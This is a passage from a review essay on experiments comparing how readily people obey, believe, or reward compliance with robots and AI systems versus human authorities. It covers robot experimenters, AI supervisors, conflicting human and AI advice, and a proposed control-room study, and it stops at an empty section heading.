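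A hidden operator controlled the robot from the next room, according to the researchers' description quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The researchers had warned participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which gave the operator time to react. A follow-up, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared a robot that seemed autonomous with one that participants knew to be remote-controlled, and found no effect on obedience. It found no effect of the robot's body either. The humanoid kept 46 per cent of people working, a disc-shaped robot 38 per cent and a machine resembling a computer server 50 per cent. The groups were small, so these results can't rule out moderate differences, but they give no sign that a face and arms make people more likely to obey.

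Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, found a smaller gap, with 63 per cent of participants obeying a humanoid robot and 75 per cent obeying a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. That difference would matter to an employer, but the obedience rate doesn't capture it because it counts only how many people stay to the end.

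*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) measured how long people kept practising a task after they first asked to move on. The 60 participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach that was a human, a Nao humanoid robot or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). They could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The coach urged more practice the first four times they asked, and the fifth request ended the session. After their first request, people practised for another 1,292 seconds on average with the human, 574 with the Nao and 588 with the Roomba.

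In this experiment the human coach followed the same script as the robots and ignored any question it didn't cover, so better arguments can't explain her greater influence. The robots also ran without a hidden operator. Unlike Maj and colleagues, Haring and colleagues found no sign that people worked worse under the robots. Accuracy and time spent on each image were similar with all three coaches. A second study, with 91 US Air Force Academy cadets, gave much the same result. The cadets practised for about 28 minutes with the human and between 8 and 11 with the various robots. Their military training in obeying a chain of command evidently didn't carry over to a robot coach, even a large one.

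### Shocks and embarrassing tasks

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes an experiment in which a professor ordered 20 participants to hurt someone and a robot gave the same orders to another 20. The experiment used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, with ten switches that stop at 150 volts, because ethical rules no longer allow the full version. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The other two in the professor's group refused at switches 7 and 9, and the other two in the robot's group both refused at switch 8.

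The test was too small and too easy for the equal obedience rates to show much. With 18 out of 20 people obeying in each group, the true rates could still differ by around 20 percentage points in either direction. A study would need roughly 230 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap like the one between 63 and 75 per cent. The procedure also stops at the voltage where disobedience was most common in Milgram's own experiments. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports 90 per cent obedience among 40 people in the standard form of the same procedure. Nearly everyone seems to comply with it, which would hide any difference between a weak authority and a strong one.

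Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, told 60 women that they were trying out a creativity test, run over video chat by an instructor called Gloria Smith. For half of the women, Gloria was a computer-animated character. For the other half, she was an amateur actor who copied the character's scripted behaviour. She gave up to 18 increasingly uncomfortable instructions, such as doing the chicken dance, throwing a coffee cup on the floor and pocketing a pen on the way out. Overall, 45 per cent of the women followed every instruction. Schneeberger and colleagues conclude that the two instructors had the same authority. The women found the human more likeable but didn't rate her as significantly more authoritative. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Menne, in which 77 per cent of participants did all eight embarrassing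 tasks for a human and 76 per cent did them all for a Nao robot.

### Moral and immoral instructions

A robot experimenter is in charge for only an hour or so. Two sets of experiments made the AI a supervisor at work, which is closer to the role of someone with ongoing authority over the operator.

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. People were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The first experiment suggested that perceived mind, the extent to which people credit a supervisor with mental capacities, explained this. Lanz and colleagues then varied perceived mind directly, between two AI supervisors in one experiment and between two human supervisors in another. In the fourth experiment,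 which added incentives, participants showed the same resistance to the AI. The difference also depended on participants' age and their tendency to comply without dissent.

It would be tempting to conclude that people think more carefully about right and wrong when a machine gives the order. The results of Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, suggest otherwise. In six experiments with 1,642 people, including those in pilot studies, they asked participants to imagine working for a company where a human or AI supervisor recommended something good, such as volunteering or giving money to a colleague in trouble. An organisation chart showed the supervisor above the participant, and in the first experiment participants also read that the supervisor assessed them every day. Participants stated a plan, read the recommendation and then stated a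 final plan. Xu and colleagues measured how far they had moved:

compliance = (final plan − initial plan) / (recommendation − initial plan)

Someone who planned to volunteer for 100 hours a year but settled on 258 after receiving a recommendation of 416 would score 0.5. In the first experiment, the average score was 0.67 for the human supervisor and 0.34 for the AI. The difference narrowly missed significance once the analysis controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI, but further experiments found gaps in the same direction. People therefore seem to discount an AI supervisor's instructions, whether the instructions are good or bad. A company that put an AI in charge might get less cooperation with both fraud and its safety campaign.

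Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, or worry about being judged badly. Their best evidence is an experiment in which half the participants read that the supervisor would consider their donation when evaluating them. Among them, compliance was 0.72 with the human and 0.50 with the AI. When the supervisor would ignore the donation, compliance did not differ significantly. But the statistical analyses suggest that this worry explains only part of the gap, about a ninth in one experiment and about two-fifths in another. Giving the AI a human name and a first-person introduction raised compliance from 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 for a human.

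These recommendations were closer to advice than to commands, because participants were free to ignore them. The hours and bonuses that participants gave away were also imaginary. Employees might behave differently if they had to give up a real weekend.

### The coins task

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, made obedience cost real money, and their study is by far the strongest evidence that people obey a machine and a human equally. They recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each did the following task once:

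1. Twenty coins, each worth 10 cents, appear on the screen with a minus sign.
2. One coin disappears every second. The participant can press a stop button at any time and keep the coins that remain.
3. After 12 seconds the minus sign becomes a plus sign. Participants know that it will change, but not when.
4. There is a rule: "Press the Stop-Button after the sign has changed from 'minus' to 'plus'."

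Someone who presses the button immediately keeps $2.00, while someone who follows the rule keeps at most 80 cents, so obeying costs 12 coins, or $1.20. The bonus came from one of four parts of the study, drawn at random, so the average cost was about 30 cents if each part was equally likely. Breaking the rule doesn't save time, because everyone waits out the full 20 seconds. There is no penalty for breaking it, and participants had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before they could start.

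The design follows a theory called CRISP, which explains compliance (C) by respect for rules (R), incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P). Social expectations are beliefs about what other people do and approve of, and social preferences are concern for how one's behaviour affects others. In the coins task, the incentives all favour breaking the rule and nobody else gains or loses, so the theory can explain compliance only by respect for rules as such and by social expectations.

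Suri and colleagues told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other 490 that another American Prolific user had. They had predicted more compliance with the human's rule, but 64.3 per cent followed ChatGPT's and 63.9 per cent followed the human's. Because a study can fail to find a difference if it is too small, they also tested whether the two rates were close enough to count as equal. They had set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, based on earlier work on how far participants change their behaviour to please an experimenter. The whole plausible range of the difference fell within that limit.

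The source of the rule made no significant difference to how many people participants thought would obey it either. The ChatGPT group guessed 68 per cent, and the human group guessed 67 per cent. In a later part of the study, participants said whether they would follow the rule if different shares of people disapproved of breaking it. When almost nobody disapproved, 44 per cent in each group said they would follow it. When almost everyone did, 74 per cent said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80 per cent the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. About a third of participants said they would follow the rule whatever others thought.

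Suri and colleagues also asked participants how close they felt to ChatGPT and to other Prolific users. Participants answered by overlapping two circles, on a scale from 1 (completely separate) to 11 (almost completely overlapping). The average was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for Prolific users. Surprisingly, this clear difference had no visible effect on obedience. Within the ChatGPT group, 67 per cent of those who felt closer to it followed the rule, against 62 per cent of those who felt more distant. The human group showed a similar gap, and both gaps could easily be due to chance.

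Closeness did predict what people said they would do given other people's opinions. When 61 to 80 per cent of others disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 82 per cent of those who felt close to ChatGPT said they would obey, compared with 62 per cent of those who felt distant. Each extra point on the closeness scale was associated with about two more percentage points of compliance. At that rate, ChatGPT's lower average closeness should reduce compliance by three or four points. The estimates for this part of the study are about three points lower for ChatGPT, though the difference is again within the range of chance. But the study did not assign participants to feel close or distant, so the association may arise because generally agreeable people both overlap the circles more and say they would go along with others.

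The study's main limitation is its choice of human comparison. An anonymous Prolific user isn't anyone's superior, has no special knowledge of coins and will never find out who broke the rule. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT has about as much authority as a stranger. Suri and colleagues mention their own related work, in which compliance was about the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. If it matters so little who sets the rule, the task probably measures people's respect for rules more than the authority of any particular rule setter.

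### Why some studies find a human advantage

| Source | Instruction | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Keep renaming files | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Keep doing a tedious task | 63% | 75% |
| Haring and colleagues, first study | Keep practising | 574–588 seconds | 1,292 seconds |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Do embarrassing things | No difference found | No difference found |
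| Lanz and colleagues | Do something unethical | Lower | Higher |
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | Volunteer more hours | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Suri and colleagues | Wait and lose money | 64% | 64% |

Whether a task harms others doesn't explain when people obey a human more than a machine. People gave shocks as readily for a robot as for a professor, but they resisted unethical instructions more when these came from an AI than from a human. Among the tasks that hurt nobody else, people clearly obeyed the human more when asked to rename files, but not in the coins task.

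Physical presence is a slightly better explanation. Haring and colleagues put each kind of coach either beside the participant or on a live video screen. People practised for an average of 936 seconds with a coach in the room and 700 with one on video, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Presence might therefore help explain why the human had no advantage in the video chat with Gloria or in the coins task, where participants saw nobody. But Haring and colleagues found no clear sign that the human's advantage depended on being in the room, and in Xu's experiments the human had an advantage even though the supervisors existed only in text.

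The evidence on perceived mind is also mixed. Perceived mind helped to explain the results of Lanz and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found that an overall measure of it did not explain their gap. One component, the supervisor's apparent ability to think, plan and communicate, explained some of the gap, but the apparent ability to feel pain or pleasure explained none. The gap may therefore depend on whether the supervisor seems able to form an opinion of the employee, which is close to their explanation about being judged.

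That explanation fits many of the results in the table. A person who gives up on the files does so in front of a man in a lab coat, and a person who stops practising disappoints a coach who has just asked for more. In the coins task, nobody is there to be disappointed. The explanation also fits the suggestion from the Polish shock experiments that people obey partly to avoid letting the experimenter down. The robot study is harder to explain, because the professor should have had the same advantage, but a test in which 90 per cent of people obey may not have been able to show it. Nobody has yet varied the risk of being judged across all these kinds of task, so this is only the best available guess.

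### Whose orders participants were following

In all of these experiments, a person had put the machine in charge. The Manitoba researchers introduced the robot, explained that they were testing it for the engineering department and asked for as much data as possible. A participant who thought the robot was broken had little reason to obey it, but might still have wanted to give the researchers their data. The researchers raised the possibility of a "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". If that happened, the 46 per cent were obeying the university through the robot.

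In these experiments, the machine's authority comes from people. Haring and colleagues describe their coaches as having "delegated authority", which a superior grants to a subordinate, and Geiskkovitch and colleagues suspect that a robot's perceived authority status matters more than its body or autonomy. The people who posed as volunteers in Milgram's experiments likewise seem to have got more obedience when the experimenter had left the decision to them.

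The coins task has the same problem, more severely. The researchers wrote the rule and asked ChatGPT only to say yes or no to introducing it. It said yes in 45 of 100 separate chats, and newer versions of ChatGPT consistently said no. Participants didn't know this. The researchers' screen told them that there was a rule, that it applied to everyone in the study and that ChatGPT had chosen it. Those in the ChatGPT group were much less likely to say that they had experienced the rule as coming from a real person, so they did notice the source. But they may still have followed the rule because it was part of the researchers' study. Rules that experimenters set themselves get similar compliance, usually around 60 per cent.

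In the field study *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a large robot as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60 per cent of the people it instructed complied, although no researcher had introduced it and nobody had told them it had any right to give instructions. This is better evidence that a machine can have some authority of its own, but people leaving could reasonably assume that whoever ran the building had put the robot there. Some of a robot's influence may also be expert authority. In a building evacuation experiment mentioned by Science in Poland, most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit.

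None of these studies directly tested whether the machine's authority came from the researchers. Such a test would keep the machine and its instructions the same and change only what the researchers say about them. One group might hear that the researchers want them to follow the robot, another that the robot is a demonstration about which the researchers have no view, and a third that its instructions have no official standing. If obedience collapsed in the third group, that would show that the robot's authority had come from the researchers.

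For an organisation, it may be enough that a machine's authority comes from the organisation itself, since the technician shuts down the pump whether or not the machine has authority of its own. The source of the authority starts to matter when a supervisor, who also represents the plant, tells the technician to ignore the screen.

### Why this doesn't predict who wins a conflict

Suppose that a person obeys an authority on its own whenever its pull on them is stronger than their reluctance to do what it asks. Call the reluctance *r*, the machine's pull *m* and the human's pull *h*. An experiment with one authority at a time shows whether *m* > *r* and whether *h* > *r*. If the two give opposing orders, and the person is otherwise indifferent between them, the result depends on whether *h* > *m*. With *r* = 10, *m* = 12 and *h* = 50, everyone obeys each authority when it gives orders alone,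 but everyone obeys the human when the two conflict. Nine out of ten people could therefore obey a robot, and nine out of ten a professor, in separate experiments even if the professor would win every conflict.

Even if people obey a human more than a machine in separate tests, they may not follow the human when the two conflict, because they usually prefer one of the instructions. If the man in the lab coat told a bored participant to keep renaming files while the robot said it had enough data, the participant might use the robot's statement as an excuse to leave, even though the man got far more obedience when each gave orders alone. Participants in the coins task would have a similar motive to follow whichever source let them stop the clock early.

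Disagreement can also weaken both authorities, as it seems to have done with Milgram's two matched experimenters. In the coins task, people were much more likely to follow the rule if they thought others would disapprove of breaking it. A conflicting rule from another source would give them less reason to expect disapproval, which might be one way disagreement weakens both authorities.

Repeating the coins task with two contradictory rules would therefore be a poor test unless both cost the same to follow. A cleaner test would give participants two buttons with equal payoffs. A supervisor would tell them to press one and an AI would tell them to press the other, and the experimenters would vary whether the supervisor had agreed beforehand that the AI should decide.

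## Experiments in which human and machine advice conflict

In a few experiments, a human and a machine contradicted each other in front of the same participant, which never happened in the studies of robot experimenters and AI supervisors. But both only gave advice, and the participant, playing an investor, doctor or bank manager, made the final decision. These experiments can therefore show whom people believe when a human and a machine disagree, but they provide only limited evidence about whom people would obey.

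### One recommendation against another

Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, showed 804 people two recommendations about the same stock, side by side. For half of them, an algorithm recommended buying and a group of human analysts recommended selling. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they intended to follow each recommendation.

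The average rating was 3.98 for following the algorithm and 3.73 for following the analysts, so participants did not clearly prefer either source. Their general attitudes made much more difference. The average for following the algorithm was 4.71 among participants who thought well of algorithms and 2.98 among the rest. For the analysts, it was 4.42 among those who thought well of human experts and 2.99 among the rest. Participants who were more willing to take risks rated both sources higher.

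People who were keener to follow the algorithm also tended to be keener to follow the analysts (the correlation was 0.37), which is odd because nobody can follow advice to buy a stock and advice to sell it. Pal and colleagues suggest that people who liked both sources weren't bothered by the contradiction. Some people may also agree more readily with any statement on a questionnaire. In either case, the ratings seem to measure how much people liked each source more than which one they would follow. Participants also reported their attitudes after stating their intentions, so siding with the algorithm may have led some of them to rate algorithms more favourably.

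In *Algorithm Versus Human Expert Recommendations Preferences in Decision Support*, Lyvers (2024) had participants play a bank manager deciding whether to lend to someone with a marginal credit score. A human expert and an algorithm, which both had access to the same credit databases, gave opposite recommendations. In the first study, with 207 people, 87.5 per cent approved the loan when the expert was for it and the algorithm against, and 71 per cent approved when the positions were reversed. Most people evidently wanted to lend the money, but the expert's objection put off more of them than the algorithm's did.

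In the second study, 406 people also learned how accurate each source was. Combining the two versions of the disagreement gives the share who sided with each:

| Expert's accuracy | Algorithm's accuracy | Sided with expert | Sided with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 39% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 70% | 87% | 13% |
| 70% | 90% | 27% | 73% |

Accuracy mattered far more than whether the source was human, but people also favoured the human. When the expert was 20 points more accurate, 87 per cent of people sided with the expert, compared with 73 per cent who sided with the algorithm when it had the same lead. People seem to have given the expert a fixed amount of extra weight for being human, rather than caring less about the algorithm's accuracy. Participants also rated how likely they were to approve the loan, and raising either source's accuracy moved those ratings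 by about the same amount, roughly 1.3 points out of 7.

The preference for the expert shrank in a third study, in which Lyvers told 800 people that they were already inclined to approve the loan or to deny it. Only 51 per cent sided with the expert when both sources were 90 per cent accurate, and 57 per cent when both were 70 per cent accurate. Comparisons between separate studies are risky, but a preference that shrinks this much after a small change to the scenario is probably weak. Real operators often have an opinion before anyone advises them, so the third study may be closer to their situation.

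Some older experiments used a military task. Lyons and Stokes, in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, had participants work with a human aid and an automated tool at the same time. Pearson et al. (2016) extended this by asking 126 people to choose the safest route for a convoy when the human and the tool disagreed. Participants trusted the tool less as their workload increased and trusted the human more as perceived risk increased. If the same happened on a night shift, an emergency would make the technician more inclined to side with the supervisor.

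But results from students may not apply to technicians. *Leading the Convoy* compared 126 undergraduates with 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38, on the same kind of task. It concluded that life experience and specialised training can greatly change how people perceive a situation and what they decide to do.

### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people go along with others. Under informational influence, a person treats someone else's view as evidence about the right answer. Under normative influence, the person wants approval or to avoid trouble. For example, a supervisor may tell a technician to keep a pump running when an AI monitor recommends shutting it down. A technician who shuts it down because the monitor is usually right is responding to informational influence, while one who leaves it running to avoid annoying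 the supervisor is responding to normative influence. The two influences are hard to separate in practice because a senior person often has both more knowledge and more power.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to separate them with a medical task that required no medical knowledge. Sixty people played an assistant physician deciding whether patients had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis. For each patient, they saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, human or AI. The symptom pointed to the right disease two-thirds of the time, and each clinician was right equally often.

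Because every clue was equally good, someone who cared only about accuracy would count the clues for each disease and ignore where they came from. Zhong and colleagues therefore treated people's response to the amount of evidence as informational influence. They treated any extra weight on one kind of adviser as normative influence. To measure the weights, they used this equation:

log odds of appendicitis = *b* + Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *n*<sub>i</sub> ln(*a*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *a*<sub>i</sub>))

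Here *i* is the type of clue (the symptom, human advice or AI advice), *a*<sub>i</sub> is its accuracy, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of clues of that type for appendicitis minus the number against. The constant *b* allows for people's general leaning towards one disease. A weight *w*<sub>i</sub> of 1 means people used the clue as its accuracy warrants. With an accuracy of two-thirds, the logarithm is ln 2, so each clue should double the odds of the disease it supports.

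Participants gave their own information, the symptom, a weight of 1.41, compared with 1.00 for human advisers and 0.87 for AI advisers. This means they used the human advice correctly, but treated an AI that was right 67 per cent of the time as if it were right about 65 per cent of the time. They treated the symptom as if it were right 73 per cent of the time. The difference in weight between human and AI advice was statistically significant, but much smaller than the difference between either and the symptom.

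In the simplest conflicts, one human and one AI disagreed, and the symptom supported one of them. Participants followed the symptom 87 per cent of the time when the human agreed with it and 81 per cent when the AI did, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when the evidence was evenly balanced. Participants followed the symptom in 69 per cent of choices when one human supported it and two AIs opposed it, but in 57 per cent when one AI supported it and two humans opposed it.

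People's confidence rose with the evidence in much the same way for human and machine advisers. Zhong and colleagues describe the informational influence of the two as equivalent, but they accept that their test could rule out only a large difference.

It is doubtful whether the extra weight on human advice was normative. The advisers were entries in a fictitious medical record, so participants had no approval to gain or disapproval to avoid. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people have internalised a preference for human advice that works without visible pressure. But they also acknowledge that participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as the humans, which would produce the same weights through informational rather than normative influence.

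In a second study, with 50 people, the advisers' accuracy varied from 56 to 99 per cent, and a bar chart showed it for each patient. Three advisers of one kind now opposed one of the other. The preference for humans disappeared. Participants gave both kinds of adviser a very low weight of 0.30, which amounts to treating an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time as if they were right 66 per cent of the time. They also gave less weight to the symptom (0.72).

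People considered the advisers' accuracy as well as their number. They followed the majority in about 75 per cent of cases when its members were more accurate than the lone dissenter, and in about 32 per cent when they were less accurate. It made no difference whether the majority was human or AI.

It is unclear whether displaying accuracy removes a preference for human advice. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figures may have drawn participants' attention away from who was giving the advice, but also that the extra numbers may have overloaded them. The second explanation is plausible, because participants chose the likelier disease 68 per cent of the time both when the evidence made it 56 per cent probable and when it made it 99 per cent probable. They seem to have noticed which side was more accurate but not by how much. Lyvers's participants had only two accuracy figures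 to compare, and in the second loan study they still preferred the human.

Peer opinion can also outweigh advice from a human or AI expert. *When expert recommendation contradicts peer opinion*, an online experiment by Penn State researchers, found that human and AI experts were equally influential when they recommended a photo for a business profile. Neither could change people's minds by criticising a photo that other users liked.

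### Cadets who received advice

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a field study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of them worked with a robot assistant in command-and-control exercises, and the other 21 worked with a human assistant. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After choosing, the cadet read the assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths and chose again. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, even if more soldiers died, and the cadet made a final choice.

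The first recommendation changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original choice.

Each cadet received both recommendations from the same assistant, so none had to choose between a human and a machine. The study shows how people respond when one source reverses its advice, and it suggests that the later recommendation can undo much of the earlier one. That effect is uncertain, because every cadet received the recommendations in the same order and no group answered three times without advice. The robot and the human produced similar results, but with so few cadets, the true difference between them could be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

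The order of the advice may matter in the pump case, because a supervisor will often speak after the alarm has appeared. If the technician then followed the supervisor, they may have done so partly because the supervisor spoke last.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which a single adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, could disagree with the participant's own judgment. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received the adviser's recommendation and could change their answers. In the easier trials where the AI contradicted them, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for young, university-educated members of the public. But cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44 per cent of those trials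 compared with 45 per cent. Cadets responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than to whether it was human.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent correct in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The difference in following bad advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the public had taken the survey three years before the cadets, and the study can't isolate the effect of training.

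### An 80 per cent supervisor and a 90 per cent AI

How much should a difference in accuracy matter? Suppose that a supervisor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bearing is about to fail, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

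- The AI is right and the supervisor is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- The supervisor is right and the AI is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

They therefore disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and the AI is right in about 69 per cent of those (0.18 / 0.26). The log-odds equation gives the same answer with both weights set to 1, since ln 9 − ln 4 = ln 2.25, and odds of 2.25 to 1 equal a probability of about 69 per cent.

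The errors of two sources are rarely independent. If the supervisor relies on the same temperature sensor as the AI, a faulty sensor will mislead both. The next table keeps their accuracy at 80 and 90 per cent and changes only how often they are both wrong at the same time.

| Both wrong | Only AI right | Only supervisor right | AI right, if they disagree | Both right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
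| 2% (independent) | 18% | 8% | 69% | 97% |
| 6% | 14% | 4% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 89% |

The second and third columns always differ by 10 percentage points, the difference in overall accuracy. As shared errors become more common, disagreements become rarer, so the same 10-point lead makes up a larger share of them. Sharing information in this way therefore strengthens the case for believing the AI when the two disagree, but also makes their agreement less reassuring.

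Knowledge that only the supervisor holds can reverse the result. In the earlier example, a newly fitted bearing vibrates for its first few hours. If nobody has entered the repair in the AI's records, the supervisor might be right 95 per cent of the time on such nights and the AI only 70 per cent. The supervisor alone is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and the AI alone with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the supervisor is right in 89 per cent of disagreements. Such nights can be rare enough to leave the overall figures at 80 and 90 per cent.

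The technician therefore needs to know whether the supervisor has information that the AI system lacks, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the supervisor for a reason. An answer like "They changed that bearing at four o'clock" should change what the technician believes a lot, and far more than hearing the order repeated more firmly.

The assumption of even odds also matters a great deal. Suppose only one bearing in twenty is about to fail, and each source is as accurate on good bearings as on bad ones. If the AI raises an alarm and the supervisor disputes it, the chance of failure is about 11 per cent. The technician should then believe the supervisor, but shutting down might still be the better decision, since an 11 per cent chance of a fire could easily be worse than a spoiled batch.

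### Whom to believe and whom to obey

These calculations don't account for rank. If the AI and the supervisor swapped places in the organisation but each remained as accurate as before, the answer would still be 69 per cent. The technician can accept that figure and still follow the order to keep the pump running.

If operators obeyed whichever source they thought more likely to be right, a supervisor's order would count only when the technician's own estimate favoured it, so the order would become advice. The estimates would also be rough. A technician doesn't know that the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, and a different assumption about how often bearings fail changes the answer from 69 per cent to 11. Two technicians could therefore make reasonable calculations in the same situation and do opposite things.

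An operator who accepts the supervisor's right to decide can still use the probability of danger to judge when to object or escalate. There is no fixed percentage at which the danger outweighs the order, because that also depends on what could go wrong.

Participants in the experiments with two advisers made the decision themselves, so they never had to act against their own beliefs. A bank manager who thought the algorithm was right could follow it. Zhong and colleagues point out that they told participants nothing about the advisers' positions in the hierarchy, although seniority matters in real hospitals. The slightly greater weight their participants gave to human advice is therefore weak evidence of how people act when the human adviser is their boss and can penalise them for ignoring an order.

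### The missing experiment

No experiment in medicine, the military or management appears to have tested what participants do when their actual superior and an AI disagree. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 120 articles but limited its scope to AI that advises and leaves the decision to a human. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) compared decisions to shoot with and without AI that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people felt confident in what they could see. The study did not test what happens when a commander contradicts the labels.

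Flight simulator experiments come closest to testing a conflict between a supervisor and an AI system. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes experiments in which airline pilots flew towards Dallas-Fort Worth in busy traffic. A controller directed their aircraft and an onboard collision-avoidance system could issue resolution advisories, so both had a recognised role in directing the pilot. But a controller isn't the pilot's boss, and the researchers urged pilots to use their best judgment. Aviation also has a rule for this conflict, and what people do without one is a harder question.

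To fill the gap, researchers would need a supervisor whom participants expect to keep working for. They could hire temporary staff for a week in a simulated control room, where a shift supervisor allocates the work and writes their assessments, and an AI monitor also gives instructions. During the first few days, participants would see how often each source was right. This is more realistic than showing accuracy figures on a screen, and it may change the result, since Baines and colleagues report that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones.

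Later in the week, the supervisor would order a participant to open one valve just as the AI ordered them to open another. As with the two buttons suggested for the coins task, neither choice should cost more than the other. Doing nothing would have to be as costly as choosing wrongly, or participants might just wait. The researchers would vary two things separately:

| | Company rules let the supervisor decide | Company rules let the AI decide |
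|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor more accurate** | Both point to the supervisor | Accuracy and the rules conflict |
| **AI more accurate** | Accuracy and the rules conflict | Both point to the AI |

Participants' choices would depend mainly on accuracy if people obey whichever source they believe, and mainly on the rules if they obey whoever is entitled to decide. They might also follow the supervisor in all four groups, perhaps because the supervisor writes the assessment. Right after each conflict, participants would say privately which source they thought was right and earn a small bonus for a correct answer. The researchers could then count how many people had obeyed a source they didn't believe.

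Other groups would receive the second instruction from a human specialist instead of the AI, to test whether it matters that the source is a machine. The order of the two instructions should be random. Some sessions could also let participants call a plant manager, since a sensible operator would often want to escalate.

The experiment would need about 300 people across the four main groups, with 150 on each side of the comparison, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 60 and 75 per cent of people following the supervisor. Employing that many people for a week is expensive. A cheaper version could use existing teams, such as nurses in a hospital's training ward whose own charge nurse orders one dose while the software orders another. The charge nurse would have to act the part convincingly, and the researchers would have to find two doses that the nurses considered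 equally safe.

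## How reward and blame affect whom operators follow

Whom an operator follows depends partly on how the operator expects other people to judge the choice afterwards. A technician may believe the pump monitor but still obey the supervisor, because the supervisor writes the technician's assessment, or may doubt the monitor but follow it anyway, because "the system told me to" seems a safer excuse than "I thought I knew better". Researchers have studied how managers, mock jurors and the public make such judgments, but in none of these experiments did a supervisor order an operator to do the opposite of what an AI advised.

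### Smaller bonuses for overriding an AI

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants made simple diagnostic decisions with an AI's advice, and others played the managers who paid them bonuses. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, some managers could see all the recommendations, some could see only one, and some could see none. Decision-makers who overrode the AI received lower bonuses, even when their own knowledge had led to a better result.

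Kremer explains in a Cambridge Judge Business School seminar abstract, *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024), that managers blamed people for overriding the AI even though the managers knew that overrides tended to serve their own interests. The decision-makers then made too little use of their own knowledge. According to a blog post about the research, *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly.

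Kremer theorizes that managers press people to follow the AI while keeping the option of blaming them if things go wrong. People in that position follow the AI to protect themselves from blame as well as to be accurate.

Neither the abstract nor the press release gives the size of the bonus cut, so the pressure on the decision-makers is hard to judge. According to the press release, decisions get worse when people use AI in this way, but Kremer claims in the abstract only that organisations gain less from AI than they could. A company might make better decisions than it did before using AI and still waste much of what its staff know.

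*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) found that people also reduce the pay of workers who use AI. This doesn't contradict Kremer's result, because everyone in his experiment had the AI's advice and the penalty was for rejecting it. A worker could plausibly get less credit for good work done with an AI and more blame for bad work done against its advice. At the plant, where the monitor is already running, the penalty for going against its advice matters more.

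### How sure an operator has to be

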